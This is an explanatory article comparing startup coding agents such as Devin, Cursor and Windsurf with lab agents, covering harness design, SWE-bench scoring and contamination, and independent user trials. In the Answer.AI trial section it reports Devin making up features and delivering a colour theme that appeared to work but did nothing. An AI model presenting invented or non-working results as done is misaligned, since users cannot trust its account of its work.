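# Devin, Cursor and other startup coding agents compared with Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Google Jules

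## What a coding agent consists of, and what it means to lead

A coding agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop with tools, so it can read, edit, run and test code over many steps without a person directing each one. Coding agents became widely known in March 2024, when the startup Cognition showed Devin, an "AI software engineer" that worked through programming tasks on its own. Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, and its rival Windsurf also built agents. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, OpenAI released Codex and Google released Jules.

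Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are labs that train frontier models from scratch. Cognition, Anysphere and Windsurf began as startups that built products on other companies' models, often from the labs they would soon compete with. When such a product works well, the credit may belong to the startup or to the lab that trained its model. So whether the startups were ahead in what their agents could do, or only in packaging, depends on which part of the agent was responsible for its performance.

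An agent is usually divided into two parts, the model and the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, represents them as a pair ⟨M, H⟩. The harness is everything around the model: the standing instructions, the tools, the loop, the handling of the growing conversation, and the rules for stopping. Many papers call it a scaffold.

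### One bug fix, step by step

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes how Devin fixed a bug in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. It is a useful example because the task was small and Devin got it wrong the first time. Devin's harness is proprietary, so the mechanics described here come from two harnesses with public code, OpenAI's terminal agent Codex CLI and SWE-agent, which a Princeton group built for research.

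The run starts with the text of a bug report, which the harness wraps in a longer prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex CLI includes: instructions written for the particular model, a definition of each tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current directory, and finally the user's request. The model then returns either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message with no tool call.

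Next the agent must find the right file. The model picks search terms from the bug report, and the harness determines what a search returns. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues capped searches at 50 results, prompted the model for a narrower query when a search exceeded that, and showed files 100 lines at a time.

The agent then edits the code. The scikit-learn report described a one-line repair, and Devin inserted that line exactly as written, just before the function's return statement. The line used a variable that did not exist yet. Devin also copied test code from the report into the project's test file, ran it, and got errors. It corrected the first edit, ran the test again, and stopped when it passed. In the benchmark run, a script collected the changed files as a patch. A cloud agent, which works on a remote machine while the user does something else, would normally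 open a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. A local agent works on the user's computer and can leave the edited files there.

| Step | Model | Harness | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text in | Receives the prompt | Adds instructions and tool definitions | Holds a copy of the repository |
| Files searched | Picks search terms and files to open | Runs the search, trims the results | Gives access to the files |
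| Edit made | Writes the new code and picks its place | Saves it, may reject broken syntax | Stores the changed file |
| Tests run | Picks which test to run | Starts the command, returns the output | Needs the project's dependencies |
| Error read, second edit | Works out the cause | Keeps the history within limits | Runs the test again |
| Pull request out | Stops calling tools | Collects the changes and submits them | Needs network access and credentials |

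The machine column matters because an agent needs a working environment to test its edits. Cognition cloned the repository and set up the Python environment before Devin started. If scikit-learn will not install, the agent has no useful test error to read and has to guess at its second edit.

The harness matters more in long runs. A model has a context window, which limits the amount of text per call, and every tool output uses some of it. According to Bolin, Codex CLI replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a threshold. SWE-agent reduces every output except the last five to a single line.

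Post-training, the further training of an already trained model, can improve every entry in the model column. An outsider often cannot tell what it contributed, for example whether Devin reran the test because the prompt told it to or because someone had trained a model to do so. Guo and colleagues describe a general shift of planning, tool use, checking and error recovery from the harness into the model's parameters. If they are right, an advantage that a startup got from clever harness work in 2024 could come built into a lab's next model.

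Failed runs give some idea of how much the model and the harness each contribute to failure. Yang and colleagues had a language model categorize 248 failures by SWE-agent when it was running on GPT-4 Turbo. In 52.0% of them, the agent had written a fix that was wrong or too specific, which a search tool can't directly correct. In another 23.4%, one failed edit led to more. A harness can help with these failures, and SWE-agent's runs a syntax checker on each edit and discards the ones that break the file.

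### How SWE-bench scores a fix

Most early claims about coding agents rest on one benchmark, *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and turned at least one test from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) counts 850 tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. The benchmark therefore mainly measures how well agents repair a few mature Python libraries.

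An agent gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the human fix, but not the tests. The scorer applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests: those that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and those that passed both before and after, which catch damage to the rest of the project. The patch gets credit only if every test passes. In a clean example from SymPy, a library for algebra, the issue shows that one function crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the hidden test checks that the same input now gives the right expression.

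Cognition used the terms "unassisted" and "assisted" for the 2023 baselines, which tested models rather than agents. Jimenez and colleagues gave each model a single prompt containing the issue and some files, and asked for a patch in one go. In the set-up Cognition called unassisted, a keyword-ranking formula called BM25 chose the files, and Claude 2, the best model they tested at the time, resolved 1.96% of the issues. In the set-up it called assisted, which Jimenez and colleagues called "oracle" retrieval, the model got exactly the files that the human fix had changed, and Claude 2 resolved 4.8%.

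With a limit of 27,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), BM25 found none of the relevant files in almost half the tasks. But even when given the right files, Claude 2 failed on more than 95% of the issues. In both conditions the model had no loop in which to open another file, run a test or see an error message. The word "unassisted" is therefore misleading, because the unassisted models had far less help than Devin did. Cognition's launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, describes all the other models as assisted, yet the 1.96% it quotes as the previous record is an unassisted score. The technical report, published a few days later, says that neither baseline is strictly comparable. Putting Devin's 13.86% next to 1.96% compares an agent with a bare model, and Cognition did not name the models inside Devin.

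### Why old scores do not carry over

Some SWE-bench tasks were close to impossible. In one, the issue describes a scikit-learn function that ignores its "copy" setting, but the hidden test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the maintainers settled on in a discussion the agent never sees. OpenAI used the benchmark in its own risk assessments, so it hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks for such problems. Three people labelled each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them raised a serious objection. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly for vague descriptions or for tests that might reject a valid fix, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI and the benchmark's creators published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

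A 2025 score on Verified therefore can't be compared directly with a March 2024 score on the original benchmark. With the best harness OpenAI tried, the same GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Part of the rise reflects an easier mix of tasks, since developers estimated that fewer than a tenth of the Verified tasks would take an hour or more. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect from removing impossible ones.

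In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, starting with faulty tasks. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentions, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. The 59.4% applies only to those 138 hard tasks, but that is still about 82 of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 cannot be solved as written, an agent can score at most about 84% without cheating, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

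The other reason was contamination. OpenAI showed that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce human fixes or task details from memory, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, as one would expect if it had seen the answers. Contamination affects startups and labs alike when they use the same models, so it distorts comparisons between them less than comparisons over time, where a newer model may have seen more of the answers.

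The replacement OpenAI recommended, SWE-bench Pro, has problems too. OpenAI later estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Even one evaluator's scores on the same benchmark can change with its testing setup. Epoch AI, a research institute, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and notes that it substantially upgraded its own harness in February 2026. Old scores are still some evidence of which agent was ahead at the time, provided both faced the same tasks, but they don't show what any of these products can do now.

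### What existed before Devin

Code completion came before coding agents. In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a model that could write a short function from a description. The company reused the name for its agent four years later. GitHub Copilot, built on the 2021 model, suggested the next lines as a programmer typed. It had 400,000 subscribers in its first month of public release, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. With these tools the programmer carried out the loop herself, accepting a suggestion, running the code, reading the error and trying again.

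Open-source projects began to automate that loop in 2023. AutoGPT gave GPT-4 a goal and let it choose its next steps. GPT-Engineer generated a small program from a written description, and Aider edited files in a user's repository from the terminal. Sweep came closest to what Cognition later sold. A user filed an issue on GitHub, and Sweep opened a pull request in response.

So "the first AI software engineer" has to mean something narrower than the first program to turn an issue into a pull request, such as the first agent to do so reliably, or the first commercial one with a full working computer of its own. Academic priority is no clearer. In May 2024, about two months after the Devin launch, Yang and colleagues at Princeton described SWE-agent as, to their knowledge, the first work on language agents for end-to-end software engineering. Cognition could claim to be first with a product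 and the Princeton group with research, because nobody had agreed on what would count.

### Three meanings of "ahead"

It helps to give the different kinds of lead separate names, because the evidence for each is different.

A company has a *form lead* if it was the first to release a kind of product, such as a cloud agent that takes a task in plain words and returns a pull request. If that kind of product is described precisely enough, release dates show who was first. A form lead can matter a great deal commercially, but it doesn't indicate how often the agent succeeds.

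An agent has a *harness lead* if it succeeds more often than another agent using the same model. Showing this requires testing both harnesses with that model on the same tasks. The gap can be large. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, depending on the harness.

A *model lead* is a higher success rate that comes from a better model. To measure it, a test keeps the harness fixed and changes the model. SWE-bench publishes such a table, called "Bash Only", next to its main leaderboard, which mixes systems of every design. Willison points out that the February 2026 results in that table were not self-reported by the labs. A startup that only rents models cannot hold a model lead over its suppliers for long, unless a supplier keeps its best model from rivals or sells it to the startup before using it itself. The more direct way to gain a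 model lead is for the startup to post-train its own model, perhaps starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

A lead in the harness cannot be fully separated from a lead in the model. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model trained with particular conventions for using tools may do worse in an unfamiliar harness, even a well-designed one. The paper comes from Tessl, which has its own open-source harness. The effect of training favours labs, which can train a model in the harness they ship, and makes a "same model" comparison only partly fair.

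A form lead by itself is only packaging. A harness lead means more, because if Devin fixes a bug that the same model fails to fix in a lab's own harness, Devin is the more capable agent, even if Cognition trained no model of its own. A model lead is the strongest claim a startup could make against the labs, and it needs the most evidence, because the startup has to show that its own training made the difference rather than the base model.

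## Cognition's Devin

On 12 March 2024 Cognition announced Devin in a blog post by its chief executive, Scott Wu. Devin worked in a sandbox on a remote computer, where it had a shell for running commands, a code editor and a web browser. The user gave it a task in ordinary language, followed its progress reports and could correct it along the way. Wu credited "advances in long-term reasoning and planning" but gave no details.

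The post came with seven demonstrations. In one, Devin read a blog post about ControlNet, a method for steering image generators, and got it running on a cloud service to make pictures with hidden messages. In another, it built a website that simulates the Game of Life, added features as the user requested them, and put the site online. It also fixed bugs in an open-source book on competitive programming, set up fine-tuning for a language model given only a link to a research repository, worked on a GitHub issue, and fixed logarithm calculations in SymPy. The seventh task came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work.

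Most of these tasks required something a code-completion tool could not do, however good its model, such as installing packages, looking up documentation or putting a site online. The demonstrations are therefore good evidence of a lead in form, but weak evidence of how often Devin succeeded, because Cognition chose which runs to show.

Few outsiders could test Devin, since new users had to join a waitlist. According to The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI-powered software developer Devin for better programming*, Devin built a working browser extension for Andrew Kean Gao, a computer science student and early tester, but got stuck partway through building a chess game in which the player competes against a language model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Devin*, judged from the early evidence that Devin was far ahead of earlier agents at carrying out long tasks and fixing its own mistakes.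 He added that Cognition was not saying how it had done this.

*Codebreakers*, a Forbes profile of Cognition (Shrivastava and Nieva, 2024), describes Devin as a "fledgling coding assistant" just before Christmas 2023, when the company's staff tried it on a server installation they had struggled with for hours.

### The SWE-bench test

The launch post also gave Devin's score on SWE-bench, and three days later Cognition explained how it had run the test. To save time, it used a random quarter of the benchmark, 570 of the 2,294 tasks. Devin got a copy of each repository and a standard prompt containing only the text of the issue. Each project's later history contains the human fix, so Cognition deleted that history and removed the link to GitHub to keep Devin from downloading the fix with an ordinary update command. Devin had up to 45 minutes per task, without human help. A script then undid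 any changes Devin had made to the test files and scored the patch.

Devin solved 79 of the 570 tasks, or 13.86%. Given the size of the sample, it would probably have scored between 11% and 17% on the whole benchmark. Sampling error therefore can't explain its lead over Claude 2, which scored 4.80% with assistance and 1.96% without.

But the baselines were bare models rather than agents. Cognition said neither set of baselines was strictly comparable, so it charted the higher one. It published no test that changed only the model or only the harness, so the gap between Devin and the baselines combines the effects of the model, the tools, the loop and a prepared working environment.

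Cognition argued that the loop helped, citing the 72% of successful runs that took more than ten minutes. But a slow agent would also produce long runs, and Cognition gave no running times for the failures. The scikit-learn repair is better evidence, because a model with only one attempt could not have corrected Devin's faulty first edit.

The report also describes two failures. One SymPy task concerned comparisons involving the floor and ceiling functions, which round numbers down and up. Devin edited the code for a different function and changed only one of the four comparison operators it needed to change. In a scikit-learn task, Devin had to add an option to all the functions that load datasets, but it missed two of the files. In the SymPy task, Devin seems not to have understood the library, which a better harness would be unlikely to fix. The scikit-learn failure looks more like poor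 bookkeeping, which a harness could help with, for example by making the agent list every relevant file before it starts.

In a separate experiment, Cognition gave Devin the hidden tests along with the issue, and its success rate rose to 23% on 100 sampled tasks. In one Django task, Devin added a print statement, ran the test, and used the output to find the bug. In another, the test required an exact error message that nobody could have worked out from the issue. Cognition warned that the 23% is not comparable with other SWE-bench results. With only 100 tasks, the margin of error is about eight points either way.

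In the experiment, Devin had the exact tests it needed to pass and could run them as often as time allowed, but it still failed 77% of the tasks. It probably failed most of them because it couldn't find or write the right fix. A better model was more likely to help with that than better tools.

Devin might also have copied some of the human fixes from the web or memorized them in training. Cognition's staff inspected the successful runs by hand to check that Devin had not found a fix online. Memorization is harder to rule out, and Cognition conceded that Devin's underlying models would have been trained on data from these repositories, but noted that the baseline models had too.

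Other companies soon passed Devin's score. By August 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Move over Devin, Cosine's Genie takes the AI coding crown* (2024), the startup Cosine claimed 30% for its agent Genie, and Amazon's Q and Factory's Code Droid had scored 19%. By this measure, any lead in capability Devin had in March was gone within five months.

### The Upwork video

Wu claimed in the launch post that Devin could do "real jobs on Upwork", and the accompanying video was described as a chance to watch it get paid for its work. About a month later Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a video disputing this. Brown is a developer who has worked for Amazon, IBM and Sun Microsystems, according to freeCodeCamp's *The ultimate dev skill is integration testing*.

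The customer, a computer vision engineer named Felipe, wanted to run the models in a public repository but could not get the software versions to match. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* quotes his job post, which asked for detailed instructions for running them on a server rented from Amazon. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the post and told it to figure the job out. Devin wrote code, ran a model and compiled a report on the results, so Felipe would not have received the instructions he asked for. He later made his own video about what Devin got wrong.

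Brown also noticed that a bug Devin fixed in the video was in a file Devin had created itself, not one from the repository. He found that the repository's own instructions still worked with a small change, so most of Devin's coding was unnecessary. The job took Devin many hours, while Brown did what the customer had asked for in about 30 minutes. Another critic, the machine learning engineer Devansh, pointed out that the words "road damage" were visible in the Upwork search box, which suggested that Cognition had searched for a suitable job.

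Of these criticisms, the mismatch with the job post does the most damage to the claim that Devin was capable. The video shows that Devin could get an unfamiliar computer vision model to run, but not that it could do the job a customer wanted, and it does not show anyone paying for the work. The time Devin took matters least, since the user of a cloud agent can do something else while it works. Picking a suitable job is normal in a promotional video. Devin's repair of its own bug even counts in its favour, because Devin used the same skill to rescue its scikit-learn fix, although a viewer could easily have thought that it was repairing someone else's code.

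Cognition did not answer Brown's analysis on its blog. Its next post after the SWE-bench report was a product update on 5 June, and the launch post still includes the sentence about Upwork. People who later tested Devin seem to have accepted Brown's analysis. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), by the research lab Answer.AI, calls the demonstration decisively debunked in a footnote.

### Trials by paying users

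Answer.AI's post reports the most detailed independent test of the early product. Over a month, team members gave Devin 20 tasks from their own work, and they published each task's description and outcome. The results for the team's four categories of task were as follows.

| Type of task | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
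| Do research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |

In the first task, Devin successfully moved data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet. It read the documentation for both services without help and told the user which menus to click to set up access. The task took about an hour, but the user spent only a few minutes on it. Devin also built a tool for checking the historical positions of Jupiter and Saturn for a user who gave all his instructions from a phone. The third success was a set of research notes on how to build a Discord bot, although the code in them was not fully correct.

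Devin often took a long time to fail. One user asked it to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which Railway does not support. Devin spent more than a day on the task and made up features. It got stuck parsing web pages when asked to collect an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar. It also produced a colour theme that seemed to work until the user tried to change it and found that it had no effect. One team member spent several hours trying to get a feature out of Devin, gave up, and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes. The team could not find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed, so users could not give Devin only those tasks.

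Devin did not succeed at any of the nine tasks on existing code, the kind of work SWE-bench is supposed to measure. The team's unusual tools may be part of the reason. At least six of the 14 failures involved nbdev, a system for developing software in notebooks, or FastHTML, a web framework. Models have presumably seen much less code written with these than with Django. Hamel Husain, a member of the team, said Devin struggled with Answer.AI's internal tools even with plenty of documentation and examples. He did not have this problem with Cursor, where he could correct the work in small steps.

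That comparison with Cursor matters because both products could draw on models from the labs. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* is not a controlled test, since the team did not repeat all 20 tasks in Cursor and did not know which models Devin was using. But it suggests how a lead in product form could become a handicap. In an editor, the programmer notices the first wrong step and corrects it, while a cloud agent may build on the same mistake for hours. An agent has to be fairly reliable before leaving it alone saves time, and Devin was not reliable enough.

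A smaller trial had similar results. An engineer at Liquid AI tried Devin on ten tasks in the company's chat application, and reported in *Testing Devin* (2024) that one succeeded fully and one partly, at a cost of $212. The full success was the simplest task, creating a stand-in for a database to make other code easier to test.

Liquid AI nevertheless kept its subscription. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer wrote that he had learnt to expect Devin to do 30 to 50% of a task rather than all of it. For example, Devin would work endlessly on tests for one large, complicated function, so it was better to split the function into smaller ones and test them separately. This verdict is more favourable than Answer.AI's, but the engineer was now doing some of the planning that Cognition had advertised Devin as able to do.

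Both trials are consistent with the SWE-bench result, since an agent that fails six out of seven well-documented bug reports will probably fail most other tasks too. The trials do contradict the description of Devin as a fully autonomous engineer. They came nine months after the launch, when Cognition had already released several updates.

### Which models did the work

At launch, outsiders could only guess which models Devin used. The Decoder suggested GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3, and by August 2024 VentureBeat was describing Devin as powered by GPT-4. OpenAI then gave Cognition early access to o1, a series of models that reason at length before answering. Cognition's *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (September 2024) describes Devin as a system that makes many different model calls to plan, act, use tools and evaluate results. Devin therefore did not have to depend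 on a single model.

The version customers used ran on models Cognition had post-trained on its own data. To measure the effect of o1 separately, Cognition built a simplified version called Devin-Base and replaced GPT-4o with o1 models in some of its parts. Cognition reported significant improvements on cognition-golden, its internal benchmark. The SWE-bench report had no comparison like this, which changed the model and kept most of the harness.

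One task shows how Devin did better with o1-preview than with GPT-4o. Devin had to analyse the sentiment of a social media post with two programming libraries, and Cognition had set the task up so that the program would crash with an error about a third library, "emoji". The solution was to install an older version of emoji rather than look for a fault in its code, and it appeared on the GitHub page of one of the other two libraries. With o1-preview, Devin consistently looked online and found this answer, whereas with GPT-4o it often made a mistake at this point, although it also had a browser.

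o1 still needed a different harness. Many prompts at the time asked models to think out loud, but Cognition found that o1 often did better when it gave only its final answer. It was also more easily distracted by unnecessary text. A harness written for GPT-4o could therefore hide some of o1's advantage, and Cognition expected more work before o1 was fully integrated into the product.

The size of the improvement is hard to determine because Cognition gave the Devin-Base scores only in a chart. The newsletter Duo Discover reports about 25% with GPT-4 and 75% with o1. The 25% may well be right, but the 75% is probably a misreading, because Cognition gives 74.2% as the score of the production version, which uses post-trained models.

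The 74.2% score is the best evidence that Cognition contributed more than a harness in 2024. If Devin-Base with GPT-4o really scored about 25%, the production version did about three times as well. Post-training can't be credited with the whole difference, because Cognition had also simplified Devin-Base in other ways it did not specify. Still, Cognition was a startup improving the labs' models with its own data, which is a possible route to a lead in models.

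The score's usefulness depends on the benchmark. In one of its tasks, Devin has to build a dashboard that displays a live feed of data. A second AI agent plays the user and asks for a particular password. A third logs in to the finished dashboard and checks a list of requirements, such as whether it contains more than five graphs. The result is a score between 0 and 1, which Cognition averages over several attempts. Such an average can include partial credit, so 74.2% does not necessarily mean that Devin completed 74.2% of the tasks.

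Cognition also trained Devin on tasks of this kind. It split the benchmark into training and test sets, and Devin could learn from its occasional successes on hard tasks in the training set. Cognition says the production version was never trained on the test tasks. But unlike Devin-Base, the version with post-training had been trained on similar tasks under similar rules.

The trials give a reason to doubt that Devin's training carried over well to other work. About three months after Cognition reported an internal score of 74.2%, Answer.AI tried Devin on 20 tasks and it succeeded at three. The measures are different, and Answer.AI chose some awkward tasks. But post-training on realistic tasks should have helped with customers' tasks, and on this evidence the internal score was a poor guide to Devin's performance on them.

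Cognition then started using Anthropic's models, including Sonnet 3.6, an informal name for the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. In *Building an autonomous AI engineer*, an interview on one of Anthropic's customer pages, Wu calls it the biggest leap Cognition had seen on its internal benchmark. He says the number of merged pull requests per week rose 3.5-fold when Cognition adopted the model.

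If the figure is right, the new model made a large difference to a product whose harness and training data stayed with the same company. But the figure comes from a page that Anthropic uses to sell Claude, and Wu was talking about Cognition's own use of Devin, so Cognition's employees decided what to merge. He gives no starting number and does not say how many pull requests maintainers rejected. He also attributes the rise to the many new tasks that people could start to do with the model. If people hand over 3.5 times as many tasks, merged pull requests can rise 3.5 times even if the merge rate stays the same. The claim is good evidence that the model made Devin more useful, but it does not measure how much more often Devin succeeded.

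The same interview contains the best argument that the harness matters. Wu says about 50 to 70 engineers work on fitting models into Cognition's products. Whenever Cognition switches part of the work to a different model, they have to adjust the prompts, tool definitions, context management, and the system that detects when a run is going off track. They have also rebuilt the virtual machines many times, because an agent isn't ready to start until its machine has the latest code and the right packages.

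The harness takes a lot of work, but much of it is keeping up with other companies' new models. Walden Yan, Cognition's co-founder and chief product officer, says in the interview that the company usually switches to a new model on the first day if it is confident the model is strictly better. He adds that Cognition sent Anthropic many examples as feedback, and that these improved later Claude models. Those improvements presumably also reached Anthropic's other customers and its own coding agent, in which case some of what Cognition learnt from running Devin helped its competitors.

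In 2025 Cognition rebuilt Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reported that the new version was more than twice as fast and 12% better on its internal tests of junior developer work. It kept the old version available for users who preferred it. Because the model and the harness changed together, these figures don't show which was responsible for the improvement. The rebuild does show that Cognition couldn't simply put any new model into the old harness.

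### From Slack to the terminal

For most of 2024 Cognition worked on speed and reliability. Its September update made Devin up to 80% faster on common tasks, partly because it got stuck in loops less often, according to *Cognition Labs' Devin gets Major Upgrades* (McKay, 2024). Another update in early December let users give Devin work from Slack or their code editor and let Devin respond to review comments on its pull requests. Cognition made Devin generally available on 10 December 2024, nine months after its launch.

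Cognition released Devin 2.0 in April 2025. That month it cut the lowest price from $500 a month to $20, plus a charge for usage, according to gentic.news' *Devin*. This made it much cheaper to find out whether Devin was useful for a particular kind of task. Around the same time, Cognition added Devin Wiki, which writes documentation for a codebase, and Devin Search, which answers questions about it. In later versions, according to Wikipedia's article *Devin AI*, one agent can give tasks to others, and Devin estimates its own confidence and asks for clarification when that confidence is too low. Asking first makes an agent less likely to spend a day on an impossible task, as Devin did with Railway.

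Cognition's account of the early product became more modest over time. In March 2024, Wu promised that Devin could carry out complex tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". In November 2025, Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* said Devin had started out on small projects.

By then Cognition had bought Windsurf and was training its own SWE series of coding models. In April 2026 it added Devin to Windsurf's editor, so programmers could use a local agent for work they wanted to follow closely and a cloud agent for work they wanted to leave unattended. This was a partial move towards the closer supervision that Answer.AI had preferred. Amplifying's *Devin*, an entry in a tracker of coding agents, lists command-line and desktop access, code review and automated tasks.

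In September 2026 Devin was available as Devin Cloud, Devin Desktop and a terminal version called Devin CLI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, Cognition offered it in the desktop and terminal versions and added it to the mix of models in the cloud version. Cognition's *GPT-6 Astra is now available in Devin* (2026) also reports that Astra came second on FrontierCode 1.1, Cognition's own benchmark of whether code is good enough to merge. It scored within 0.4 points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the top two models both came from labs that sold competing agents.

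## Cursor and Windsurf: agents inside the code editor

Devin began as an agent that worked alone, and Cognition added an editor later. Cursor and Windsurf instead began as code editors with AI features, and their makers gradually let the model take over more of the programmer's work. Both are modified versions of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's free editor.

### From completion to agent

Before it had an agent, Cursor had three main AI features, according to Fireworks AI, which runs models for Anysphere. A completion tool, then named Copilot++, predicted the programmer's next edit from her recent changes. A keyboard shortcut let her describe a change to selected code. A chat panel answered questions about the whole codebase, and she could insert its suggestions into her files. She had to run the code herself and report any errors to the model.

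In mid-2024 Anysphere added Composer, a panel in which one request could change several files. The company later gave the same name to a coding model. According to Cursor's release notes, version 0.42 at first let Composer edit only files already in its context, to prevent hallucinations, but an update to that version removed the limit.

Cursor's *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages* (2024), a changelog entry from 24 November, then announced an "early version of an agent" that could pick its own context and use the terminal. In version 0.44 the agent could also see exit codes, which show whether a command succeeded. It could read errors from the linter, a program that checks code without running it, and try to fix them. Cursor's agent could now search, edit, run a command and repair its own mistakes, much as Devin had done in the scikit-learn example. On 19 February 2025 Anysphere made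 Agent the default mode and merged it with chat and Composer, according to Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh* (2025).

Windsurf's maker started in 2021 as Exafunction, which helped companies use graphics processors more efficiently. It became Codeium in 2022 and sold AI extensions for other companies' editors, according to Cognition's *The Next Chapter*. It released the Windsurf editor, which included an agent named Cascade, on 13 November 2024, 11 days before Cursor's preview.

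Cognition's *Windsurf Launch* (2024), which Codeium wrote before Cognition bought the business, describes how Cascade could edit and add files, search text, list folders and run code. Cascade also kept track of what the programmer did by hand, so she could write a difficult function herself and then ask it to continue without explaining what she had changed.

Codeium called Windsurf the first agentic IDE (integrated development environment, an editor with built-in tools for running and debugging code). Its 11-day lead over Cursor hardly matters, but both startups had a local agent on sale or in preview at least a few weeks before Anthropic, OpenAI or Google released the agents that now compete with them.

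### What the startups built themselves

Cursor's users can choose between frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The chosen model determines what the agent searches for, what it changes and which commands it runs. Anysphere and Codeium built most of the other parts of their agents, some of which include smaller models.

| Part | What it does | Where the reasoning comes from |
|---|---|---|
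| Agent loop | Passes requests and results between the model and the tools | Usually a lab's model |
| Codebase search | Finds code related to a task | The startup's search system, with the agent's model choosing what to search for |
| Edit application | Turns a sketched change into a complete file | In Cursor in 2024, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Anysphere had trained further |
| Completion | Predicts the programmer's next edit | In Cursor, Anysphere's own model |
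| Checkpoints | Let the user return to an earlier state | No model needed |
| Command approval | Lets the user check a command before it runs | The user |

Anysphere has given the most detail about applying edits. When a frontier model suggests a change in chat, it often writes only the new lines, which then have to be merged into the existing file. In *Editing Files at 1000 Tokens per Second*, Sanger (2024) explains that GPT-4o and similar models were slow and error-prone at large edits, and that an agent could get stuck in an infinite loop while attempting one.

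Anysphere therefore had a frontier model plan the change and a specialized model rewrite the whole file to include it. A list of changed lines would have been shorter, but models had probably seen more complete files than such lists in training, and they are bad at counting line numbers.

When a small change requires rewriting a long file, Cursor's software saves time by using the existing file to guess the next stretch of text, since most of the new file is identical to the old one. The model checks many guessed tokens at once instead of writing them one by one, and generates new text only where the guess is wrong. With this method, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced about 1,000 tokens per second, roughly 13 times its ordinary speed.

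To train the model, Anysphere started with instructions for editing selected code. GPT-4 wrote a chat response to each instruction, and a language model applied the suggested change to the file. Anysphere added examples built from real uses of the apply feature. It then tested several models on about 450 edits, with Claude 3 Opus as the grader. The trained Llama model almost matched Claude 3 Opus and beat GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Sanger acknowledges that the grader was probably biased towards Claude models, but this can't explain why a Llama model beat OpenAI's models.

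This is evidence that a startup's own model could beat some of the labs' models at a narrow task. But the startup's model only applied edits that a frontier model had worked out. SWE-agent's failures also came more often from a wrong fix than from a botched edit.

Search could matter more, because an agent that never opens the right file has little chance of fixing it. Semantic search usually turns each piece of code into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search for "check the password" can then find a function named "authenticate", which an exact text search would miss. Cursor reports on its research page that semantic search made its agent 12.5% more accurate. Codeium's tool, Riptide, searched with a language model, and Codeium claimed that it was three times as accurate as the best systems that use such lists of numbers.

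Both figures come from the companies that sell the tools. Cursor's is more useful here because it measures the agent's results, not just the search results. If Anysphere kept the model the same, the figure shows that this part of the harness helped. It doesn't show that Cursor's agent beat a lab's agent, which might have found the same files another way.

Anysphere trained its completion model, Cursor Tab, on how users responded to its suggestions. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28%. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. This improves the editor but is little evidence of how well the agent works, because the agent has to plan many steps ahead.

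Checkpoints and command approval make a local agent much safer to use, because an agent with terminal access can delete files or install the wrong package on the user's own computer. Cursor 0.44 let users edit a command before it ran, and kept checkpoints after the editor restarted. Users who did not want to approve each command could turn on "Yolo Mode", which ran commands automatically. Anysphere also experimented with a "shadow workspace", a hidden editor window where the AI could try out changes without disturbing the user.

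These features address the problem Answer.AI had with Devin's long unattended runs. They don't make the model better at programming, and a lab could copy most of them.

### Did a new Claude model make the agents possible?

Anthropic released its improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Cascade and Cursor's agent came out 22 and 33 days later, respectively. Cognition also reported a large improvement in Devin after adopting the model. The new model may have made editor agents workable.

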